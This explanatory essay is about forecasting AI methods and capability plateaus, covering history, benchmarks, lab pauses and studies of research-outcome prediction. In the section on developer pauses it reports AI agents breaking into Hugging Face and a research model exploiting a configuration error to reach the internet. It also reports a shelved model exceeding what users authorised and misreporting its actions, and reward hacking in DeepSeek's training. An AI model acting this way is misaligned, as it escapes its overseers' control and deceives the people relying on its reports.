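# Forecasting which AI learning methods will succeed, and whether capability plateaus can be predicted

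## Methods, capabilities and the meanings of "plateau"

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today learn from data. Their builders choose a mathematical structure with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that adjusts those numbers until the system does well on examples. Together, the structure and procedure are the system's method. Researchers have changed methods several times since the 1950s, and the best systems have meanwhile become far more capable. Forecasters therefore have to predict both which method will succeed and how capable the best systems will be by a given date.

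Public argument often confuses claims about methods with claims about capability. "Language models are a dead end" is a claim about a method, and it implies that AI capability will stall by 2028 only if nobody finds a replacement in time. A forecaster can easily be right about one and wrong about the other. Someone who bet in 2015 that computers would write fluent essays by 2023, and expected the LSTM to do it (long short-term memory, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward), would have been right about the capability but wrong about the method. An enthusiast for multi-layer networks in 1990 could have been right about the method but wrong about the date by twenty years. A forecaster can also predict capability with no view about methods, by extending a trend line. This assumes that the search over methods, which is mostly trial and error, will keep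 producing improvements at about the old rate.

### From the perceptron to reasoning models

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. It added up its weighted inputs, answered yes or no, and adjusted the weights after each mistake. Networks with several layers can represent far more, but they were hard to train until backpropagation became popular after a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large datasets, became the dominant approach to image recognition after 2012, when a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which processes the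 words of a passage in parallel and learns which words are relevant to each other. In 2022 OpenAI turned transformers into assistants, first InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, by training them on human feedback. People rank a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They do this with reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error with a reward for success.

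The transformer displaced the LSTM, but later advances added to the transformer. A reasoning model is usually still a transformer, and it is still a multi-layer network trained with backpropagation. So it is often unclear where one method ends and the next begins. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts both the switch to transformers and the arrival of reasoning models as "software progress". Yet it also remarks that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models released almost six years apart, do not look very different as algorithms. Whether the transformer or a series of modifications to it succeeded over those six years depends on how narrowly one defines a method.

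### Training, loss, compute and benchmarks

Training a language model means having it assign probabilities to the next word in a text (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one), then adjusting its parameters so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For one word, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word, so a probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of one gives zero. Training lowers the average loss. Some people instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of ten means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. According to UA.News' Chinese-language report *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI proposed perplexity in November 2026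 as the closest thing to an IQ for models and promised to publish it regularly. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A better method reaches the same capability with less compute, and researchers express the saving as a multiple. Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute times this efficiency gain. A laboratory that uses five times as much compute on a method ten times as efficient raises its effective compute fiftyfold. Because effective compute combines the two factors, growth in one can hide a slowdown in the other.

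Low loss is not what anybody ultimately wants from a model. People want it to write working code or answer medical questions, and for that researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score has no natural unit, which is one reason why METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a time horizon instead. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, or estimate the time where no timing exists, and then run each model on the same tasks, typically eight times. They fit a curve for the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. The formula METR gives can be rearranged as

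p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long.

A five-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for five hours, and the model usually finishes much faster. Horizons also differ by type of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. AI capability includes many separate abilities, and one can plateau while others continue to improve.

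### Four causes of a flat curve

When a curve flattens, the cause is a better guide than the shape to what is likely to happen next. If the benchmark is saturated, a better one will reveal the growth it concealed. A shortage ends when supply catches up, and a deliberate pause ends when someone decides to end it. Further progress has to wait until researchers find a better method only if the current one has reached its limit.

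A method is exhausted when additional compute and data bring little improvement on a measure that still has room for it. More often, a method is exhausted only relative to a rival, because it keeps improving but the rival improves faster. Epoch AI describes a comparison of LSTMs with modern transformers from the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The LSTM gained less from each increase in scale, which was enough reason to drop it, but these figures don't show that it stopped improving. The training runs were very small by present standards, and Epoch AI warns against extrapolating the gap to large models.

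Capabilities can also plateau because an input runs short, even when the method is sound. Text worth training on is finite, chips and power stations take time to build, and money may run out first. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, says in remarks reported by UA.News that more capability requires exponentially more money. If each equal gain in capability costs, say, ten times as much as the last, a laboratory on a constant budget will see its curve flatten. Shortages don't always slow progress, though, because laboratories can substitute one input for another. Epoch AI observes that capabilities rose over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

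An apparent plateau can also come from the benchmark itself. Once strong systems all score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer separates them, and the curve goes flat even if the systems are still improving. Faulty questions make this happen sooner. If 2% of the tasks in a suite were broken, every model would stop at 98%, and METR points out that its method would then put every model's 99% time horizon at zero. Time horizons have no maximum score, so as a task suite saturates, the estimates become noisy before they level off. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. With all of them included, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, its horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, and a handful of tasks accounted for nearly all of the difference. When the analyst improved the model's results by altering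 the data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours because the fitted curve became steeper. Small changes in the tasks or results could therefore make these estimates show a plateau or a leap.

The remaining cause, developers holding back, was mostly theoretical until 2026. That August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that a coming model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September, a research model exploited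 a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause lasted 11 days. Training restarted on October 1, but the company didn't disclose this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

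OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company shelved it in late September because it had missed OpenAI's safety and alignment standards: in tests it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and misreported what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, it was still an improvement on paper over GPT-6 Astra, the model then on sale, and OpenAI hoped to reuse its base model. Unlike stopping a training run, which delays the capability itself, shelving a finished model only keeps the capability out of the public record. A chart of released models would therefore have missed a gain that was visible in a chart of internal ones.

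After a short gap, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, relays OpenAI's own figures, in which the model scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A developer's figure on one benchmark is weak evidence for a rate of progress, but it is hard to reconcile with a stall.

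In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower capability gains because, he said, AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. He expected progress to "still seem fast" even with a slowdown (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On November 30 he disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses any frontier-advancing model in research on making later models more capable. Smaller internal research continues and should make up part of the lost time, and the company says it will extend the pretraining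 delay if security is not good enough by January (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*).

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and that the company kept launching products throughout. It still accepts that the schedule slipped, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The objection matters for forecasting even if the laboratories are telling the truth, because a company whose next training run had disappointed would leave much the same public evidence as one that had chosen to wait: a late model and a statement about safety. Distinguishing the two requires internal results, or an auditor who has seen them.

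### Slower growth, and two kinds of ceiling

"Progress has plateaued" can mean that growth has slowed, that the current method has a limit, or that the whole field has one. People confuse these claims, which need quite different evidence.

Showing that growth has slowed requires comparing growth rates on the same measure over two periods, each long enough for the difference to exceed the noise, which is large. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the long-run pace of one doubling every six or seven months, the ends of that interval are about two years of progress apart. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but a single disappointing release still can't establish a slowdown. Slower growth also need not lead to a ceiling, since a logarithm rises ever more slowly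 but eventually passes every value.

Showing that a method has a ceiling requires either varying its scale, with adequate inputs and an unsaturated measure of performance, or proving mathematically that it cannot do something. A chart of the best AI systems is poor evidence of a ceiling because it mixes methods. The overall line could keep rising while each method flattened in turn, if replacements arrived soon enough. The line could also flatten during a chip shortage even though the method in use could still improve.

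A ceiling for the field is a far stronger claim. It covers methods that nobody has invented yet, so experiments on existing systems cannot establish it. A limit that applies to every method could support it, such as the energy or money available, or a limit in the task itself. For example, no predictor can average better than 50% on fair coin flips, and some of the loss on ordinary text is presumably unavoidable for the same reason. But a task limit caps only one measure. Most evidence offered for a ceiling on AI is about only one method or one measure.

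### What makes a forecast testable

The forecast "AI will hit a wall soon" cannot be proven false, because its author can always reinterpret "wall" and "soon". A checkable forecast needs a measure, a threshold, a date and a probability. The probability matters because a forecast made at 70% can fail without having been a bad forecast. If a forecaster makes many forecasts at 70%, about seven in ten should come true. This match between stated probabilities and outcomes is called calibration.

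Even a careful forecast can be hard to check. METR's researchers extrapolated their long-run trend to a time horizon of 167 working hours, about a month of labour, in 2030. This forecast has a measure, a threshold and a date but, in this short form, no probability. Nobody can test whether a model has reached 167 hours with a suite that has no task over 30 hours, so someone will have to build longer tasks first, and the choice of tasks will affect the answer. The answer also depends on the version of the measure. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, enough to change whether a close forecast counts as correct.

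After 2026, a forecaster also has to say whether a claim concerns what laboratories can build or what they release, and what happens to the forecast if they pause. "No publicly available model will pass this threshold by the end of 2027" could come true because the methods failed or because companies withheld their best models, and those outcomes would support very different views. Forecasts about methods need a similar clause. Engineers have been replacing parts of the transformer for years, so a forecaster who predicts that "the leading system in 2030 will not be a transformer" has to say in advance how many parts can be replaced before the system no longer counts as one.

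## Which learning methods researchers backed and dismissed

Researchers seldom write down which method they expect to succeed, and even more rarely say when. *Betting on Bets*, by Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, describes three years of collecting scientific bets from AI researchers for a magazine column. Everyone approved of the idea, but almost nobody offered a bet. Evidence of what people expected therefore comes mostly from lectures, slides, memoirs and blog posts. Three episodes left better records than most. In 1995, two colleagues bet on the future of neural networks. In 2012, a contest overturned expert opinion about those networks. In 2024, outsiders published guesses about how OpenAI had built o1, shortly before another laboratory reported trying several of the same ideas.

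### The 1995 wagers on neural networks

Larry Jackel headed the adaptive systems research group at Bell Labs. Guyon recalls in *Data Mining History* (2016) that Jackel's colleagues there in the 1990s included Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Vladimir Vapnik. Vapnik was the leading advocate of the support vector machine (SVM), a rival to neural networks. In 1995 he and Jackel made two bets, and Hinton summarised their terms in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*.

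Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. By this he meant a theory that gave the conditions under which such a network works and bounds on its errors on new data. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, on the condition that he would still win if he found the theory himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big networks of that kind.

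Jackel lost the bet about theory, and Vapnik lost the bet about use. Hinton thinks both men were wrong about what was holding the networks back, which needed bigger computers and datasets but didn't need the theory. Still, Vapnik would probably have won a bet with Jackel on which method researchers would prefer in 2005. By Hinton's account, most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s, though psychologists and companies that detected credit card fraud still used it.

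Researchers had good reasons to prefer SVMs. An SVM uses a fixed recipe to expand each input into a very large set of features, then finds the flat boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin. The kernel trick makes this practical by computing how similar two examples are without writing out their features. Unlike a neural network, whose inner layers learn new features, an SVM learns only how much weight to give each feature it already has.

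Because of this restriction, SVMs were much easier to train. Campbell's (2000) tutorial lists three advantages: training minimises a convex function, there are few settings to adjust, and users don't have to find the right architecture by experiment. Any minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so people who train an SVM on the same data with the same settings get the same answer. Neural network results could vary because they depended on the random starting weights and, to a large extent, on the trainer's skill.

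SVMs also had better theory, or at least a better reputation for it. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, claimed that special properties of the decision boundary ensured good performance on new data. Burges, in another SVM tutorial, wrote more cautiously that no theory at the time guaranteed good performance for SVMs, although several arguments supported the high accuracy people observed. So SVMs did not strictly meet the standard that Jackel had set for neural networks either.

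*A Simple Introduction to Support Vector Machines* (Law, 2011) reports that the SVM made errors on 1.1% of handwritten digits in testing, the same rate as LeNet 4, a carefully constructed neural network. Given this tie, it was sensible to choose the method that took less work. Jackel and Vapnik both knew such comparisons at first hand, having co-written one, *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), in the year of their wagers.

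Opinion also moved quickly. Breiman (1995) complained that backpropagation networks were machine learning's "current panacea", and cited medical images of bones on which a neural network scored 95% and a crude decision-tree program 96%. Three years later, in *Support vector machines*, Hearst introduced the SVM as an "interesting new racehorse".

Nobody in 1995 could have run the experiment needed to show that neural networks would eventually outperform support vector machines (SVMs). Hinton estimates that computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. Researchers also set the starting weights too low, so the error signal faded as it passed back through the layers. Those who preferred SVMs were reading the available evidence correctly, but it came from a scale at which neural networks had no advantage.

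### ImageNet and the 2012 result

In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, who had just arrived at Princeton, began collecting labelled images of almost every kind of object. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* tells the story, partly from her memoir. A mentor told her, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." Some doubts were practical, since Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that the labelling would take more than 18 years. They finished in two only because of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. People also doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many pictures.

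Li had built an earlier dataset of 9,000 images and found that vision algorithms did better with larger and more varied training sets. This gave her a reason to collect data, but it wasn't evidence for neural networks in particular, and she was hardly thinking about them.

The finished dataset, ImageNet, held 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. The main computer-vision conference accepted it as a poster in 2009, and Li then turned a subset of 1.4 million images into an annual contest. SVMs won the first two years. The 2010 winner was only slightly better than existing work, and the 2011 winner barely improved on it. Li began to wonder whether she had lost her bet. In 2012 Hinton's group entered its deep network, AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label 85% of the time, 10 percentage points above the 2011 winner.

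Progress had plateaued by 2011. The best entries had hardly improved for two years on a benchmark where they still got a quarter of the answers wrong, so the benchmark was not saturated. The plateau was due to the methods people were entering, and it ended at the next contest.

Very few people expected the improvement to come from neural networks. Hinton had worked on them since the 1970s. LeCun had built networks at Bell Labs that at one point read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States, but the results were poor when he and others tried larger and more complex images. AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

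The extra size required graphics processors (GPUs), chips that Nvidia made for video games. In 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use these chips for other calculations. Investors disliked the expense, and downloads of CUDA fell for three years after 2009. Hinton's group used CUDA in 2009 to train a network to recognise speech, and the quality of the results surprised him. He told about a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards. His advice, three years before AlexNet, was probably the best public clue that large networks were about to work. An outsider still had to weigh it against some fifteen years of disappointing results on images.

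A reader who commented on Understanding AI's article argued that the conventional wisdom had been right, because neural networks, large datasets and GPUs each achieved little alone and only the combination worked. The critics were right about the networks they had seen, but they were wrong to extend that judgment to networks a thousand times larger.

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that people did not find the combination sooner because failed experiments were too expensive. Researchers could have built impressive networks on the supercomputers of earlier decades if they had known the right techniques. But to find those techniques, they would have had to run a great many failed prototypes on the same machines, and nobody would pay for that. Once a single cheap GPU was enough for an experiment, a researcher with almost no funding could afford to fail repeatedly.

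Branwen adds that competition made the delay worse. When computers are weak and datasets small, a researcher can always gain accuracy by building in knowledge of the problem. The general method then looks worst when people are deciding what to fund, so it gets little research, and its poor record seems to confirm the decision. Branwen calls this an "epistemic trap" and thinks it was inescapable. He argues that introducing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference. Researchers tried residual networks, which let signals skip past layers, in the 1980s to no effect, and others reinvented them in 2015.

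Nobody can check what would have happened if backpropagation had come earlier, so the evidence doesn't establish that the trap was inescapable. The argument about cost is stronger. It fits Hinton's remark about starting weights, since researchers find the right ones by training networks that fail. But it gives a forecaster little help in choosing a method, because a neglected method with poor results may be caught in the trap or may simply be bad, and an outsider can't tell which. Branwen acknowledges this difficulty when he asks which graph he should have believed in the 1990s and cannot think of one.

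### The guesses about o1

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to productively use its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. OpenAI disclosed little else, so outsiders tried to work out the rest.

In their lecture slides *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, Rush and Ritter considered four ways OpenAI might have trained the model. The first, which they called "guess and check", has the model attempt each problem many times and trains it on the attempts that reach the right answer. The second uses process rewards, where another model scores every step of the reasoning. The third uses tree search, which explores many possible continuations and learns from the best, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess and Go. The fourth trains the model on failed attempts followed by successful corrections. Rush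 and Ritter thought guess and check was extremely simple and easy to scale, and it had given good results in past work. They rated it lower because they knew of no evidence that it would teach a model to plan or to correct itself.

Many people guessed that OpenAI's o1 used search. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a plan for reproducing o1, made search one of its four components. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital introduced an interview with *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* by saying that o1 combined language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, first guessed that OpenAI had used process rewards in training and a shallow search when the model answered.

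By December he had changed his mind. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he argued that OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with no tree search and no reward for each step. He had a little evidence from Tulu 3, a model he and his colleagues had trained, which began to produce phrases like "wait, let me check that" when they ran similar training for longer than was useful. His new guess was still more elaborate than it needed to be, since he thought OpenAI also used other language models to find where a failed solution went wrong and suggest a better next step.

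Lambert said he had made his first guess by taking OpenAI's statements at face value. One of his readers replied that doing the same had led him to the opposite view, because OpenAI called o1 a model, and a program that ran a search would have been a system. The limited public evidence could support either view.

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a reasoning model and a long account of its training, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek began with a language model that had gone through pretraining only, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program gave each answer a reward, r, for being correct and for following the required format. DeepSeek then calculated how far each answer stood above or below the rest of its group:

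A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training made answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

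DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had designed it to do so and DeepSeek had given it no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. The training method was very close to guess and check, except that R1-Zero also learned from its wrong answers. Rush and Ritter had seen no evidence of such self-correction and had listed this as a weakness, although the possibility had not been tested.

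DeepSeek also tried and abandoned two of the more sophisticated candidates, process rewards and tree search. With process rewards, its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step was correct. When a model did the judging, the model in training learned to produce steps that scored well without being right, a problem known as reward hacking. Tree search was difficult because text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game can. When DeepSeek capped the number of continuations, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. It also depended on a second model to estimate how promising each partial answer was, and that model was hard to train.

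*DeepSeek-R1* warns that its failures with process rewards and tree search do not prove the approaches unworkable. Process rewards still helped to pick the best of several finished answers, and tree search could improve a model's answers after training. The finished R1 showed that a simple method was enough to match OpenAI's o1, scoring 79.8% on AIME to o1's 79.2%, but this does not settle how OpenAI built o1.

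R1-Zero may also have picked up habits of reasoning from its pretraining text, which included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. To check this, DeepSeek ran similar training on a language model for mathematics released in August 2024, before o1 existed. That model reached 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for a version with ordinary instruction training. The method therefore works without text from o1, though this model was far smaller than R1-Zero and gained far less.

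DeepSeek first tried plain reinforcement learning on two small general-purpose models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and it failed. The models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and made no meaningful progress on AIME. The gains appeared only in models with at least 32 billion parameters. A laboratory that could afford only the small models might reasonably have dropped a method that worked at larger scale. Branwen's argument about affordable failure applies here too, about twelve years after AlexNet and at a much greater scale.

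A commenter on *The problem with reasoners by Aidan McLaughin* argued that this kind of training doesn't need perfect verification, only a rough sense of which answer is better. But when DeepSeek used a model of human preferences as the reward for general questions, longer training led to reward hacking, so it used that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

### Could a general rule have picked the winners?

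Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered the best-known general rule in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first but later holds progress back. He argued that breakthroughs come instead from general methods that use growing computing power.

The rule gives an uncertain answer for 1995, because SVMs and neural networks were both general learning methods. By one standard the SVM was more general, because LeCun's networks had knowledge of images built in through applying the same small detectors to every part of a picture. A careful reader of Sutton might instead have asked which method could handle more data. An SVM that uses the kernel trick compares training examples with one another, so twice the data means about four times the comparisons, whereas a neural network needs only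 about twice the work for each pass through the data. This difference was known in 1995 and correctly favored neural networks, but it gave no indication that their win was seventeen years away.

The guesses about o1 are a fairer test, because Sutton had published his essay five years earlier and most of the people guessing had read it. *o1 a technical primer* cites the essay as a reminder that search matters as well as learning, and *Scaling of Search and Learning* opens with Sutton's statement that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Lambert, however, thought the essay favoured plain reinforcement learning. Since equally informed people used the essay to support rival predictions, it cannot have been much help in choosing between those predictions.

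DeepSeek's results gave some evidence against training a model to copy reasoning written out by people. DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. When it later added a few thousand human-style examples to make the output readable, the AIME score fell from 77.9% to 59.0%, and further training restored it. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples, so this is at most modest support for Sutton's view.

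Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues instead that an idea may win, even over a better one, because it suits the available hardware and software. AlexNet fits this explanation well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not thinking of neural networks when he backed CUDA, and it was luck that backpropagation divides neatly into small calculations that a GPU can do at the same time.

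Hooker's explanation would have helped a forecaster more than Sutton's before 2012. From 2006 anyone could have asked which neglected methods would run well on GPUs, and Hinton's group had a persuasive answer by 2009. In 1995 the same question would have helped only a forecaster who also foresaw that video game chips would be used for science. It would have been almost no help in predicting o1, because every candidate method ran on the same chips. Rush and Ritter did note that tree search has to keep many partial answers open at once, which takes a lot of computing resources, but DeepSeek abandoned it because of problems with the search itself and the model that guided it. Suitable hardware seems to be closer to a requirement than a way of choosing among methods, since it rules out some but leaves too many candidates.

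In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which companies could count on better results from more compute and data. He said the field was now returning to research, with much larger computers. He may well be right, but he has an interest in the claim because he runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that depends on finding new ideas.

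His claim is about how much the choice of method matters. If he is right, forecasters should expect larger differences between laboratories and trust simple extrapolation less, but they still won't know which method or laboratory to back. The periods are also less distinct than they sound, because reasoning models were a new method and arrived in the middle of his age of scaling. Yet DeepSeek's version of that method failed in small general-purpose models, so it needed scaling too. If finding new methods depends on being able to afford failed experiments, as Branwen argues, larger computers could speed up the search, though only those who could pay for the largest experiments would be able to run them.

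### Missing records and hindsight

People still tell all three stories because they end in success. Suppose that twenty unpopular methods each had a determined defender in 1995 and that one of them eventually won. A young researcher who read that method's history might conclude that neglect is a promising sign, even though the success rate was only 5%. Calculating the real rate would require counting the methods that people defended for decades and that never worked, and historians have written about few of those.

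Laboratories rarely publish their failures. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, uses R1 as one of its cases and draws on DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning process rewards and tree search. But even DeepSeek's account is short and gives no scores or budgets, so a reader cannot tell whether tree search failed narrowly or badly, or how hard the team tried. A method that fails may also succeed later. Residual networks, for example, could have appeared on a list of failed ideas compiled in 1990.

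Hindsight also affects accounts of the successes. Most of the evidence about ImageNet and the 1995 wagers comes from what the winning side said afterwards, in Hinton's lecture, Li's memoir and LeCun's 2012 remark that AlexNet was "proof". By 2012 Hinton had seen a network work on faster computers, so he could say that those of the 1990s had been thousands of times too slow. In 1995 the claim that neural networks only needed bigger computers would have sounded like an excuse, and defenders of a hopeless method could have said the same about theirs just as sincerely.

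This problem largely doesn't affect the Jackel–Vapnik wagers, because both men made their predictions before they knew the answer and the terms survive. But two bets between two colleagues are far too few to show how often experts choose the right method.

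## Tests of whether people or models can pick the better research idea

A test with many questions can measure how often experts choose well. Since 2025 several groups have given people or language models descriptions of competing research ideas, without the results, and asked which idea worked better. Most of these questions compare two ways of doing the same small task, so they are much narrower than the question Jackel and Vapnik bet on. But there are hundreds of them, and each has a recorded answer.

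### Pairs of ideas from conference papers

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, drew their questions from papers at ten AI conferences. A language model extracted each paper's goal, the methods it compared and their results, then described each method without revealing how well it had done. Because papers often describe rival methods briefly and perhaps unfairly, the team based those descriptions on the papers that introduced them. In one question, the forecaster has to predict which of two methods for jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to answer requests it should refuse) does better across three benchmarks.

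Wen and colleagues paired ideas only within a single paper, because separate papers may use different data or settings. The idea that did better on most benchmarks counted as the winner, and they dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Sixteen students then checked the test pairs against the original papers. The share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checking to 2.5% in the fourth. This left 1,585 test pairs. Each included at least one idea that appeared after June 1, 2024, the training data cut-off for GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model Wen's team built their system on.

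They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, or trained it further, on 6,000 other pairs with known winners. They also gave it a program that found and summarised related papers from before the cut-off date. The system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time with the same kind of search. Fine-tuning improved GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, much less, from 45.0% to 53.7%. If the data had contained an easy giveaway, the older model could probably have learned it too.

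The scoring makes these percentages hard to compare with a coin flip. Language models often favour an option because of its position, so Wen and colleagues put each question to the model twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. Suppose a model knows nothing about the ideas but gives the same answer in both orders on a fraction c of the pairs. It will be right on about half of those, so

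chance score = c / 2

A model that always picks the first idea scores zero, and one that answers at random each time scores 25%. A model that guesses can expect 50% only if it never changes its answer. Wen and colleagues described untrained models with scores near 50% as no better than random guessing, but that would be true only if those models had almost never changed their answers. For example, if GPT-4.1 was consistent on 70% of the pairs, it would have scored 35% by guessing, and its 52% would reflect some skill.

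### What 45 pairs can show

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 natural language processing researchers to compare the system with people. They chose a subset of 45 pairs they call challenging, covering five topics, and five researchers judged each topic. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and about two-thirds had published on their topic.

| Forecaster | Correct | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
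|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 of 45 | 48.9% | 34% to 63% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 of 45 | 60.0% | 46% to 74% |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 of 45 | 64.4% | 50% to 78% |

The intervals overlap heavily. They use the standard approximation p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of pairs. The system got seven more pairs right than the experts, which Wen and colleagues described as a large margin. Since both sides judged the same pairs, only those that one side got right and the other got wrong can show a difference between them. By an exact test, a lead of seven is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the experts got no more than one pair right that the system got wrong. If the two sides made their mistakes independently, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size would require roughly 150 pairs.

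The scoring favoured the experts. Each expert gave a single answer, so a guesser would be right half the time, whereas the system had to choose correctly with the two ideas presented in both orders. The system may therefore be better than the comparison suggests, but the sample is too small to establish how much better, or to rule out that the experts were equally good.

If the experts had been right 80% of the time on questions like these, their score of 22 out of 45 would have been extremely unlikely. The 60.0% for the best expert on each topic doesn't show that some of them were skilled at this, because Wen and colleagues picked the best experts by their scores on these same pairs. If five people each flipped a coin for nine pairs, the highest score would average about 69%. The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than coin-flippers would. An individual's answer matched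 the majority of the five 75.1% of the time. For coin-flippers the figure would be about 69%, rather than 50%, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

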